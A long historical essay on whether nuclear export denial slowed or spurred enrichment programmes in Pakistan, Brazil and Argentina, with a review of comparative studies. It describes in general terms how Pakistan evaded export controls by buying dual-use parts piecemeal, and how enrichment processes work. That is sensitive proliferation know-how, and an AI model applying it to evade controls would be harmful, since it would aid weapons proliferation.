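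Bhutto refused to give in to Kissinger's pressure, according to Dawn's *Bhutto faced US pressure on nuclear issue*. But Byroade reported that soon after Kissinger visited Lahore in August 1976, Bhutto offered to accept almost any extra safeguard on the plant if Washington stopped linking it to the aircraft. Byroade took this to mean that Bhutto would give up the nuclear option to avoid a confrontation. Washington never seriously considered the offer. Byroade's telegram does not mention enrichment, which Pakistan was already pursuing in secret, so Bhutto would have been giving up less than the ambassador supposed.

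General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, and two months later the United States cut off development aid over the plant. France meanwhile proposed redesigning the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that was unusable in weapons. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb. The United States learned in May 1978 that France had decided to withdraw, and Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

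Zia blamed American pressure for the cancellation. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, finds that the United States had more success with France than with West Germany, partly because it had more to offer France. Without that pressure, France might never have reopened a signed contract. But French officials also had their own reason to cancel once Zia had turned down a plant that would have served every civilian purpose he claimed.

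### Enrichment began first

Pakistan's centrifuge programme started years before the French withdrawal, so it did not begin as a response to it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in May 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Bhutto's government asked him during a visit in December 1974 to take up enrichment for Pakistan, according to Dawn's *A leaf from history the atomic option*. The Nuclear Museum dates his return with stolen centrifuge designs to December 1975 and the founding of his laboratory to 1976.

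| Date | French plant | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Negotiations begin | |
| December 1974 | Negotiations continue | Government asks Khan to take it up |
| December 1975 | France has agreed to design the plant | Khan returns from the Netherlands |
| 1976 | France delivers the plans | Khan founds his laboratory; Pakistan seeks centrifuge equipment in Britain |
| April 1978 | France is preparing to withdraw | First enrichment, by Khan's account |
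| August 1978 | Pakistan announces the cancellation | |

The date of the first enrichment, 6 April 1978, comes from a television interview with Khan, reported in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009). Khan liked to boast, but British records of the 1976 inquiries independently show that the project was under way long before France pulled out.

It is less certain how much of the project existed before A. Q. Khan came home. DefenceTalk's *Munir Ahmad Khan*, a partisan tribute to the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, credits the commission with starting the project in 1974 and choosing the site. The tribute is weak evidence by itself, but according to Joshi's *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning* (2022), Indian intelligence also reported in 1976 that Pakistan was interested in a different enrichment process, patented by a West German firm. Pakistan was therefore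 probably interested in enrichment before Khan returned, although its centrifuge programme relied on the designs he stole.

Bhutto's government could still have turned to enrichment because it expected suppliers to refuse it a reprocessing plant. India's test had made exporters warier by December 1974, but the London group had not yet met, and France was still negotiating. The government may also have wanted a secret enrichment plant because the French plant would have come with inspectors, and that motive fits the dates at least as well.

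### Parts that were on nobody's list

The 1975 guidelines covered centrifuges and the know-how to run them. Khan already had designs, so Pakistan did not need to order a complete centrifuge plant, an order that would have alerted any supplier. It bought industrial equipment piece by piece, including inverters. These control the speed of electric motors in ordinary factories as well as in centrifuges, so a supplier could not tell from an order what they were for.

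British officials learned in 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters from a company in Britain, supposedly for an ordnance factory. They had reason to suspect that the equipment was for enrichment but could find no law to stop the sale. After the company received a second inquiry, Britain consulted Washington in March 1978. *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978), a State Department memo with the British note attached, records the reply. Locke thought inverters might fall "within the spirit if not the letter" of the trigger list. He also said the United States had no information that Pakistan was doing any centrifuge work, but if Khan's date is right, his team enriched uranium nine days later.

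British law had been looser than the suppliers' list. In July 1978 a minister told parliament that when a German company bought inverters for Pakistan, Britain had not controlled even equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants, but that it now did (Hansard 1978). In November the government announced a ban on exporting inverters. A 1979 order extended licensing to parts and components, a minister explained that July (Hansard 1979).

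The Foreign Office recognised that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters and thought that delaying the programme might be the best it could achieve, according to the summary of a British file in NonPro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023).

Stopping British sales would have achieved little if Pakistan could order elsewhere, so in November 1978 Britain asked other suppliers to control inverters too. The United States sent a parallel request to twelve governments, mainly about reports that Pakistan was trying to finish the Chashma plant alone. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes the replies. Spain promised to help "block all loopholes", and the Netherlands, embarrassed by Khan's theft, cooperated fully. Sweden worried about how to control goods not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat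 called his country's export controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

Britain wanted a common list of such dual-use goods, but the suppliers did not adopt one until 1992. Until then the United States tried to block sales case by case, and by August 1981 it had sent about 300 diplomatic requests. Some succeeded only in part. France stopped selling one type of centrifuge component after 1,000 had gone through, and West Germany halted its inverter exports only after repeated prodding.

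### Fuel for the Karachi reactor

Pakistan's Karachi reactor had been under international safeguards since 1969, but after India's test Canada wanted stronger assurances. In December 1976 it limited new nuclear exports to countries that had joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. Pakistan would do neither, so Canada stopped supplying fuel, spare parts and technical help, and cancelled the sale of a fuel factory. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, blames the reactor's troubles on India's nuclear ambitions rather than Pakistan's, but Pakistan's refusal of wider inspection also protected a secret weapons programme.

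Pakistan completed its own fuel plant in 1977 and a first test bundle in 1978. Operators loaded the first Pakistani fuel in July 1980, about three and a half years after the cut-off, and by August 1990 all the fuel in the core was made in Pakistan. In *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*, Salim, Ahmed and Butt report no failures of the Pakistani fuel. Shabbir writes in *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities* that the effort also led Pakistan to develop its own uranium mining and refining.

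The reactor itself did much worse. The table averages Mian's annual figures for energy availability, roughly the share of its maximum output that the plant could deliver.

| Years | Energy availability |
|---|---|
| 1973–76 | 43% |
| 1977–78 | 26% |
| 1979–82 | 8% |
| 1983–89 | 22% |
| 1990–97 | 38% |

The plant was shut for most of 1979 for lack of fuel and parts, according to Hussain's review from the plant itself, *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*. A long overhaul of the turbine and generator also cut output in 1979–80 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2012). Output stayed low for years after Pakistan solved the fuel problem. Engineers still lacked spare parts and the designer's advice, and Hussain considers the loss of the supplier's support the main reason for the plant's frequent stoppages. The small Karachi grid, which often could not take full power, had held output down even before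 the embargo.

Hussain nevertheless calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise" because it forced Pakistan to set up its own design, computing and training departments. Pakistan did gain real skills, but the plant's electricity output did not recover for a sustained period until the 1990s, after Canada had agreed to help with safety again through the IAEA.

Home-made fuel also created a problem for inspectors, presumably because they could no longer use import records to work out how much fuel had gone into the reactor. In late 1981 the IAEA reported that it could not certify that Pakistan had diverted no used fuel. It could not do so again until early 1983, after further negotiations with Pakistan and additional safeguards at the plant. Canada had cut off supply to get more inspection, but for over a year the IAEA could give less assurance than before.

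### How much delay

A 1981 report by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits export controls with a "two-year delay" to Pakistan's enrichment programme, the highest official estimate of their effect. The agency had helped to write the requests to other governments, so it was judging its own work. The report states that one aim was to make the Pakistanis manufacture items themselves. American officials wanted this because they expected Pakistan's weak engineering to slow the work.

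The CIA was less hopeful, judging in January 1979 that controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme because Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology. This was somewhat too pessimistic, since Khan's team lacked some Dutch design improvements and had to solve a serious mechanical problem by itself. But Pakistan did learn to copy the inverters it had imported.

In the same month, American analysts forecast that the enrichment plant might be producing by 1982 and that Pakistan could test a uranium weapon by 1983, or more likely 1984. Khan said his plant reached weapons-grade enrichment by early 1983 and that he told Zia in December 1984 that a weapon was ready. By this rough comparison, the programme was at most a year or two behind the earliest forecast dates and roughly on time by the likelier one. A two-year delay fits these dates only if the analysts had already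 allowed for some of it, which is possible because they knew suppliers were tightening their controls.

Denial worked better against the French plant at Chashma. Pakistan tried to finish it alone, but it remained an "empty shell" for decades, according to an assessment cited by the Wilson Center. Few suppliers could provide a large, specialised reprocessing plant, whereas many firms in many countries could sell the industrial parts that Khan wanted. The comparison somewhat overstates how well denial worked, because a government with a working enrichment programme had less need to finish Chashma.

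Historians disagree about whether anyone could have stopped Khan. The National Security Archive thinks the Dutch may have had the best chance, in 1975, when they already suspected him of spying. It considers the British and American opportunities debatable. India did not detect the programme until 1979. Joshi argues that Indian intelligence put too much faith in the new safeguards and watched the plutonium route, which India itself had taken. American analysts also concentrated on plutonium. The controls on reprocessing may therefore have made governments less alert to the centrifuge route, which was still open.

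Sarkar describes another dispute, between historians who see preventing proliferation as a consistent American priority and others who think strategic interests often overrode it. Pakistan's case mostly supports the second view. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of the enrichment programme, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December it offered Pakistan $400 million. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now believed Washington was "reconciled" to their having the bomb.

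Pakistan eventually acquired its own enrichment capability and later expanded it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* cites evidence suggesting that the country was building two large centrifuge plants, one of them perhaps for power-reactor fuel. But Pakistan is a poor example of a country inventing what others refused to sell, because its programme began with stolen designs and foreign equipment and, according to press reports from 2009, also had Chinese help from 1976.

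### From buyer to seller

The contacts Khan made as a buyer later helped him sell. The Nuclear Museum lists an alleged deal with Iran in 1987 and an offer to Iraq that United Nations officials discovered. Libya and North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from his network. Khan publicly admitted his role in the network in 2004.

Denial only partly explains these sales. Khan stole the designs and began buying before most of the equipment was under export controls, and no supplier was likely to sell Pakistan an uninspected enrichment plant anyway. Tighter security in the Netherlands and earlier controls on industrial parts would have made his network harder to build. But once Pakistan had to buy in secret, it depended on middlemen and front companies that no export authority supervised, and they could supply other customers after Pakistan had what it needed.

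## Brazil and Argentina: secret enrichment after supply became uncertain

Brazil and Argentina each began a secret enrichment programme in about 1978, while the United States was withdrawing or threatening to withdraw nuclear supplies. Neither went on to build a weapon. Their cases come closest to showing that refusing supplies can lead a country to start a new programme of its own. But both had military governments that refused to join the NPT, and both had wanted the whole fuel cycle for years.

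### Brazil looks for a plant to buy

Brazil bought gas centrifuges from West Germany in the late 1950s for a secret enrichment project. Marcello Damy, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, later described the project to an American diplomat, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Intelligence via Three Martinis* (2017). Damy said that, with enough staff and support, his policies would almost certainly have given Brazil a rudimentary nuclear device. The diplomat thought the military government that took power in 1964 had halted this progress.

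In the late 1960s, West German officials offered to install a secret centrifuge plant at an airstrip in Minas Gerais. Brazil declined because Washington had threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric dams, according to Brazil's chief nuclear negotiator. Patti and Spektor (2020) give this account in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, drawing on American and Brazilian archives. Brazil did not start a comparable programme of its own at that point, so losing a sale was evidently not enough to cause one.

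By early 1974 Brazil was again looking into uranium enrichment. On 23 April its Ministry of Mines and Energy asked for permission to seek foreign partners for an enrichment plant in Brazil, according to a memo published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1974). The request came more than three weeks before India's nuclear test, and before the United States cast doubt on Brazil's fuel supply.

### Doubt about American fuel

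Westinghouse was building Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, which would run on American enriched uranium. In August 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could not honour its commitment to fuel Brazil's later reactors. Patti and Spektor attribute this to a shortage. The oil crisis had raised world demand for enriched uranium, and the contracts Brazil had signed two months earlier allowed for such an interruption. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap 2017), a history of both countries' programmes, dates the announcement to June and links it to India's test. A shortage fits better with the assurance American officials then gave Brazil that they would find the fuel somehow.

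At first, the suspension was probably not technology denial, though Brazilian nationalists called it a plot to hold back the economy. That became less clear in November, when Brazilian officials complained to American visitors that Washington had not suspended similar contracts with Israel and Egypt. The Americans replied that future deliveries would depend partly on customers' attitudes to how they used the fuel.

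### What West Germany sold

Brazil and West Germany began negotiating in February 1974 and signed an agreement on 27 June 1975. Brazil would buy up to eight reactors and receive help with uranium mining, enrichment and reprocessing. The sale already worried the governments then founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brazil accepted inspection of everything derived from German help, but plants it built independently would stay closed to inspectors.

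Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but in May 1974 the West German government decided not to export them, and it kept this decision from the Brazilians while the talks continued. West Germany and its partners in the Urenco consortium had agreed to keep the technology secret. Patti and Spektor also credit American pressure, but by their own account Washington learned of the negotiations only in late August, so that pressure probably confirmed a decision West Germany had already made.

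Brazil got the jet nozzle process instead. A mixture of hydrogen and a little uranium gas shoots around a tiny curved groove. The heavier uranium swings wider, and a blade splits the stream in two. Each pass enriches the uranium only slightly, so reaching reactor grade takes about 500 passes. The equipment has no fast-spinning parts, but it uses a lot of electricity, and nobody had run it on an industrial scale. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) lists making the process viable as one of West Germany's three main interests in the deal. Brazil was thus helping to pay for the development of an unproven German technology.

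The Carnegie Endowment describes the jet-nozzle programme as unsuccessful. The CIA expected one of the plants in the German package to yield "no usable enriched product". Another CIA paper, *Brazil*, describes rising costs, delays, poor management and a vicious dispute among Brazilian scientists over the enrichment process. It predicted that the number of German reactors would fall from eight to four. Only one, Angra 2, has entered service. American opposition hurt the agreement with Germany, but it would have been in trouble anyway.

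### The parallel programme

Jimmy Carter attacked the German sale in his 1976 presidential campaign. On 4 November, two days after he won, Brazil's energy minister, Shigeaki Ueki, wrote to President Ernesto Geisel with options for responding. One was "to accelerate the national projects of enrichment and reprocessing", if possible with German experts who had become Brazilian citizens. This is the most direct evidence that foreign pressure pushed Brazil towards its own technology. But the projects already existed in some form, since Ueki wrote of accelerating them. Patti and Spektor also say that nobody knows how seriously the military rulers discussed the option.

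That winter, Brazilian officials told Washington that they might accept a moratorium on the most sensitive German technology, and an American emissary offered reactors and assured fuel in return. Then an incoming American official described the talks to the press, and Vice President Mondale told Bonn that the United States was "unalterably opposed" to the transfers. Brazil broke off the talks in February 1977. Within about a year, its government authorised a covert enrichment programme.

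The programme's first task was to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant takes in. The German agreement did not provide the technology for it, and France and Britain would not sell it without full-scope safeguards. In 1979 a government working group compared an "integrated" project, tied to the state nuclear company, with an "autonomous" one. The group's report, attached to Venturini's *Notice No. 135/79* (1979), lists lower cost as the integrated project's only advantage. The disadvantages include that it would depend on others for certain inputs and could let inspectors into the São Paulo institute doing the research. The government chose the autonomous project, so it was willing to pay more to keep inspectors out.

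General Danilo Venturini, who ran the National Security Council's secretariat, restated the case in February 1985, a month before the military left power. In Venturini (1985), *Guidelines for the Autonomous Brazilian Nuclear Program*, he dates the effort to the mid-1970s and says that it intensified in the early 1980s because of "ever constraining restrictions". He complains that suppliers had changed existing agreements unilaterally. Each of the armed services had its own projects:

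- The navy was developing centrifuges and a reactor for submarines.
- The army planned a small graphite reactor "capable of producing plutonium".
- The air force was working on enrichment by laser and on "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes".

The navy first enriched uranium in a Brazilian centrifuge in 1982, and President José Sarney announced the achievement in September 1987, about nine years after the programme began. The quantities were still small. Brazil had foreign help both before and during the programme. Some of its scientists had trained at Jülich, the home of West German centrifuge research. According to the Wilson Center, the programme's plans included buying material and know-how in the international atomic "bazaar" and cooperating with Iraq, China and Argentina.

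### Argentina's diffusion plant

Argentina depended much less on enriched uranium. Its planners had chosen heavy-water power reactors, which run on natural uranium, partly because they thought enrichment was beyond a country like theirs. Only five small research reactors used American enriched uranium. The 1978 US Act ended that supply because Argentina refused full-scope safeguards. The cut-off threatened the country's research and a new export business, but not its electricity. In 1977 Argentina had agreed to build Peru a research reactor, which would also need enriched fuel.

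Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, who headed the atomic energy commission, later said he started the project because of the American cut-off, according to the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983). The dates mostly support him, since Argentine officials proposed an enrichment plant on 14 June 1978, three months after Carter signed the Act. But Dunlap also cites a memo on the project's aims that he dates to January, two months before the Act. If the date is right, the officials either expected the law or wanted the plant regardless. The memo mentions fuel for research reactors and a stronger position in international negotiations.

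The Argentine engineers chose gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more easily, so a plant repeats the step many times. The United States had declassified much of the basic theory, but not how to make the membranes or seal the compressors that move the corrosive gas. The engineers had to work these out themselves at Pilcaniyeu, a remote site in the foothills of the Andes, and at a laboratory nearby. Dunlap reconstructs the work from the papers of Eduardo Santos, one of its managers.

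| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| August 1978 | Officials sign the project's founding act |
| May 1979 | First 10 kg of uranium gas |
| February 1981 | A 20-step laboratory cascade enriches one gram |
| July 1983 | First run of a full-size test unit fails; Santos notes "Everything breaks!!" |
| 10–18 November 1983 | A 60-step run reaches 0.781% uranium-235, just short of its 0.80% target |

Castro Madero announced the success on 18 November, the day the last run ended. The plant had raised the share of uranium-235 to only about a tenth above its natural level. This only proved the principle, though repeating the same steps enough times would produce reactor fuel. Politics also influenced the timing of the announcement. A civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, was to take office three weeks later, and the CIA thought nuclear officials wanted to protect their budget.

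The full plant was supposed to produce about 500 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year from the end of 1985. That year the CIA's *Argentina* judged that technical problems would probably prevent significant output before the late 1980s. The plant closed in 1989, according to World Nuclear News. The CIA also noted that Castro Madero's public remarks indicated that Argentina had imported some of the plant's components. Yet Argentina's military president told his Brazilian counterpart, in a letter published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that the country had succeeded "without any external assistance".

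Argentina's purchase of a heavy-water plant in the same years shows how much it would pay to avoid inspection. Canada's state company would have supplied both a reactor and a heavy-water plant for the price that a West German firm charged for a reactor alone. But Canada wanted stricter safeguards, so Argentina bought the German reactor and ordered the heavy-water plant from a Swiss firm, which required inspection of that plant only. According to Dunlap, the Swiss plant cost about $1 billion, three times the original estimate, and did not start production until 1994.

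### Other explanations for the programmes

Brazil and Argentina wanted technological independence before any of these refusals. An American intelligence paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive traces Argentina's commitment to an indigenous programme back more than thirty years, and its aim of an independent fuel cycle to the mid-1960s, when it built a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant. This explains why both countries had trained people and a political case ready when supplies became uncertain, but it explains less well why Argentina took up enrichment in 1978, after designing its power programme to do without it.

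Military ambition explains parts of the Brazilian programme that worries about fuel cannot. The armed forces had insisted since 1967 on keeping the option of a nuclear explosive, which a shortage of reactor fuel could not justify. The air force also allegedly dug a 300-metre shaft for underground tests at a base in the Amazon, according to the Carnegie Endowment. No supplier was selling submarine reactors, and everything in the German agreement would have come with inspectors. Even if Brazil had received all of it, the armed forces would still have had a reason to run a separate programme.

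In Argentina, the military motive is harder to connect to enrichment. Dunlap cites a report in the newspaper Clarín that General Leopoldo Galtieri, then the country's ruler, had engineers design a laboratory for making plutonium metal and a bomb component between 1980 and 1982. But that work concerned plutonium, and the enrichment project had begun two years earlier. The project's managers added submarine fuel to their goals in 1982, the year of the Falklands war with Britain. In an estimate made after the war, US intelligence analysts expressed "great uncertainty" about Argentine intentions, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary.

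The two neighbours' rivalry also played a part, but it was mostly over prestige. A Brazilian memo of April 1974 cited Argentina's new power reactor and reprocessing plant as a reason to hurry. Yet Patti and Spektor find that Brazil's leaders in the late 1960s did not worry that their stance would alarm Argentina. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly, and Brazil sent congratulations. The CIA reported that the most suspicious officials in Brazil used the news to argue for uninspected nuclear work, but Brazil's secret programme was already about five years old.

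The American cut-off probably caused Argentina to start enriching uranium when it did. Without it, Argentina would have had fuel for its research reactors, and it had little commercial need for an enrichment plant because its power stations ran on natural uranium. The case that denial led Brazil to enrichment is weaker because Brazil was already trying to buy the technology. Refusals and American pressure probably turned its plan to import a plant under inspection into a secret effort to build one.

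### Why neither country built a bomb

Dunlap concludes that neither government seriously pursued a nuclear weapon, although both had early-stage weapons programmes that they later ended. Politics explains much of this. Alfonsín had campaigned against nuclear weapons research, and Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists thought Argentina's return to democracy and control of its army could influence the rest of Latin America.

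Alfonsín's civilian government reportedly meant to keep international inspectors out of Pilcaniyeu, as the military had. The two countries' military governments had already signed a nuclear agreement in 1980, and Dunlap traces serious diplomatic efforts back nearly a decade before either country's return to democracy. The civilian presidents took cooperation much further by visiting each other's secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the Amazon shaft.

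In July 1991 the two countries renounced all nuclear explosives and created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. That December the two countries signed an agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material, including material in home-built plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

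Denial may have helped bring the inspection agreement into force. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which gave both governments a reason to complete this step, as they did in 1994. The rule doesn't explain why they negotiated the agreement, because they had done so before it was adopted.

Neither country had to give up enrichment. Supply restrictions had helped to create a capability that could have served a weapons programme, and domestic politics and better relations then removed most of the wish to use it that way. Capability and intent can change independently, so the lack of a Brazilian or Argentine bomb does not show that denial kept the technology from spreading. The outcome also depended on luck, because the same centrifuges would have been much more dangerous if the generals had stayed in power.

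### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

Brazil now enriches uranium commercially at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, with centrifuges developed by its navy. The plant opened in 2006, and by late 2021 it could meet about 70% of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller of the country's two power reactors. Brazil buys the rest of its enrichment abroad, so nearly half a century after the fuel dispute it still lacks the self-sufficiency that the technology was supposed to bring.

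The navy's submarine is taking even longer. The navy's nuclear programme became Brazil's largest military investment in 2025, according to *Programa nuclear de la Marina pasa a liderar las inversiones militares* (Carmini, 2026). In August 2026 President Lula da Silva visited the navy's Aramar centre, where workers were assembling the submarine's reactor. He promised more money, according to *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (Correia, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also defended enrichment for peaceful purposes and linked it to national sovereignty, according to *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (RTP, 2026). *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear* (Silva and Kawaguti, 2026) discusses that year's election debate, which featured the bomb, uranium and the submarine.

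Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP dá um passo a frente para a construção do submarino* reports that the state company Nuclep finished its share of a test section of the submarine's hull in September. Engineers build a test section to check the materials and welding before they start on the real ones. Nuclep was founded to make heavy reactor parts under the 1975 German agreement. France is helping with the hull but not with the reactor, which Brazil still has to develop alone. The NPT permits naval reactors, but inspectors cannot easily track fuel inside a submarine. Brazil and the IAEA began negotiating special procedures for this in 2022.

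Argentina reactivated Pilcaniyeu in 2010, and its president inaugurated the plant again in December 2015, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* reports that the quantities enriched by then were small and that an Argentine laser method was still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2016. Argentina's May 2026 nuclear policy does not list enrichment among its four priorities, although one of them is preserving national technological capacity. The policy also gives more weight to the business case for each project, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. Pilcaniyeu would struggle to make that case because it uses gaseous diffusion, which needs about ten times as much energy as centrifuges do.

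## Studies that compare many nuclear programmes

Pakistan, Brazil and Argentina all learned to enrich uranium while suppliers were withholding nuclear exports from them or threatening to. These three successes cannot show how often denial has that result, because few histories are written about countries that gave up. Several researchers have therefore compared many countries. Their results are hard to combine because some count working machines, others decisions to seek a bomb, and others finished weapons.

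### Twenty centrifuge programmes

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former US State Department adviser, makes the best-known challenge to export controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly every state could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any goods that exporters can control. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

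Kemp gave the main figures the same year in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a book from the US Army War College. He examined the twenty countries that had acquired centrifuges by any route, noting what kind of machine each started with and whether it had foreign help. Seventeen began with simple machines. By his count, fourteen countries developed such machines without foreign help to a level that would serve a weapons programme.

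The teams were small. The American and British efforts of the early 1960s each had at most 15 technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges when they started. They needed about 15 months to reach a design fit for mass production. The average for all the programmes with known dates was 25 months, and the time typically ranged from one to three years.

Kemp's explanation is that centrifuge technology has stood still while the engineering skills of ordinary countries have kept growing. He thinks lack of access to technology stopped being a real barrier to building centrifuges during the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, suppliers organised their controls just as they were losing the ability to block this route to the bomb.

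His starting dates are also relevant to whether denial causes countries to build their own technology. Israel, France and China began centrifuge work in about 1960, Australia in 1965, and Sweden, Italy, India and Japan between 1971 and 1973. All eight started before India's 1974 test and the supplier controls that followed. Their declared aim was usually self-sufficiency in reactor fuel, which in practice only the United States and the Soviet Union then sold. Fear of depending on a supplier was evidently enough for countries to start a programme, even while the supplier was still selling.

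An earlier form of denial began in 1960, when the United States persuaded every Western research programme to keep its centrifuge work secret. Within a decade, nine countries had succeeded in developing centrifuges anyway. Most of the later programmes used American research published before the secrecy began, so "without foreign help" in Kemp's count means without foreign engineers or equipment. A stricter definition that also ruled out published foreign research would leave fewer than fourteen programmes.

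Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still hold back better centrifuges and hinder routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. The second point fits Pakistan's experience with its French reprocessing plant, which it could not finish alone. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he describes controls as a hurdle that forces a country to develop the machines itself and spend time fixing the faults. Kemp's evidence is compatible with this claim that controls cause delay.

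### From a working machine to a working plant

Kemp's average of 25 months covers only the time until a country has a design ready for mass production. To make reactor fuel or weapons material, it needs a large number of machines running together reliably for a long time. Kemp considers this a bigger job but a technically easier one, and points out that Britain used unskilled workers to make parts for its first pilot plant. But Britain also had a large nuclear industry to support them, which most countries do not.

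The slower cases suggest that the second step can take much longer than the first:

- Australia took almost six years to get a group of machines working together. Its team never had more than six people.
- Brazil opened its commercial plant 24 years after it first enriched uranium in a centrifuge.
- Iran began its programme in the mid-1980s and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006.

Each of these delays has other explanations. Brazil's civilian governments were in less of a hurry than the generals had been. Iran suspended work for part of 2003–05 under diplomatic pressure, and the design it had bought from A. Q. Khan's network was, in Kemp's view, needlessly difficult. These cases do not refute Kemp, but they show that 25 months is a poor guide to how soon a country will have a useful plant.

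A more serious weakness is how he chose his cases. All twenty countries had acquired centrifuges, so a government that tried, failed and kept quiet about it would not appear. Many of the early successes were rich industrial countries, such as Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Japan. The claim that most developing countries could do the same relies on a few cases, including China, India and Brazil, and on the reasonable inference that better tools and more published research have since made the work easier.

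Kemp thinks the design that Khan stole was so advanced, and Khan's information so incomplete, that Pakistan might have progressed faster with a simple machine of its own. In his judgement, only South Africa and Iraq received foreign help good enough and early enough to give them a useful capability sooner. If he is right, denying a country a sophisticated design could occasionally speed up its programme. But this does not establish a general rule, because Kemp cannot observe how a Pakistani programme without Khan would have gone.

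He also describes how controls might backfire without speeding up a programme. A government that cannot buy what it needs, and so builds everything at home, may be harder to detect and therefore harder to stop. Foreign intelligence services discovered several programmes through those programmes' dealings with smugglers. Libya's went unnoticed for about 16 years, and much of what American agencies eventually learned about it concerned its purchases.

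### Whether help leads to weapons

Evidence on the effects of denial also comes from countries that received nuclear help. Two statistical studies from 2009 found that the countries that got the most help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If denying technology made countries more likely to acquire weapons, those that got the most help should have been less likely to do so.

For *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year and found that those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. He reasons that civil help trains people and provides equipment, which lowers the expected cost of a bomb.

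Signing an agreement is a loose measure of receiving help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. A government might also have sought more agreements because it already wanted a weapons option.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower category he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, while ordinary civil help made no clear difference. One example is Israel, which secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s.

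Kroenig's result is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of denial, because it concerns the items that suppliers guard most closely. However, it depends on only a few recipients, and they were not randomly selected. Governments that ask for a reprocessing plant or a bomb design tend to be unusually determined, and would have been more likely than others to succeed without that help. The statistical models can control for wealth, industry and military threats, but determination is much harder to measure. Kroenig also treats all sensitive help alike, though Kemp's account suggests that some of it was nearly useless.

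Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree about whether ordinary civil nuclear trade is dangerous, but neither offers evidence that refusing help makes a country more likely to get the bomb.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Marketplace*, Eliza Gheorghe focuses on the suppliers as a group rather than the buyer. She argues that competition among suppliers makes nuclear trade risky, because each is tempted to relax its conditions to win the contract. Argentina, which turned down a cheaper Canadian offer to avoid stricter safeguards, fits her argument well.

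On this view, one supplier's refusal has little effect unless the others also refuse, so a study that records only whether a particular government refused will misjudge how much denial the buyer faced. But suppliers compete hardest when their governments are rivals, and international rivalry also gives buyers more reason to want weapons. It is therefore hard to tell whether competition among suppliers or the buyer's stronger motive caused a given programme.

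### Threats to countries that depended on trade

In earlier work covering countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that American sanctions deter new weapons programmes better than they stop existing ones. Miller dates the deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat believable by writing sanctions into law. The governments that went ahead with weapons programmes after that were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose from a break with the United States.

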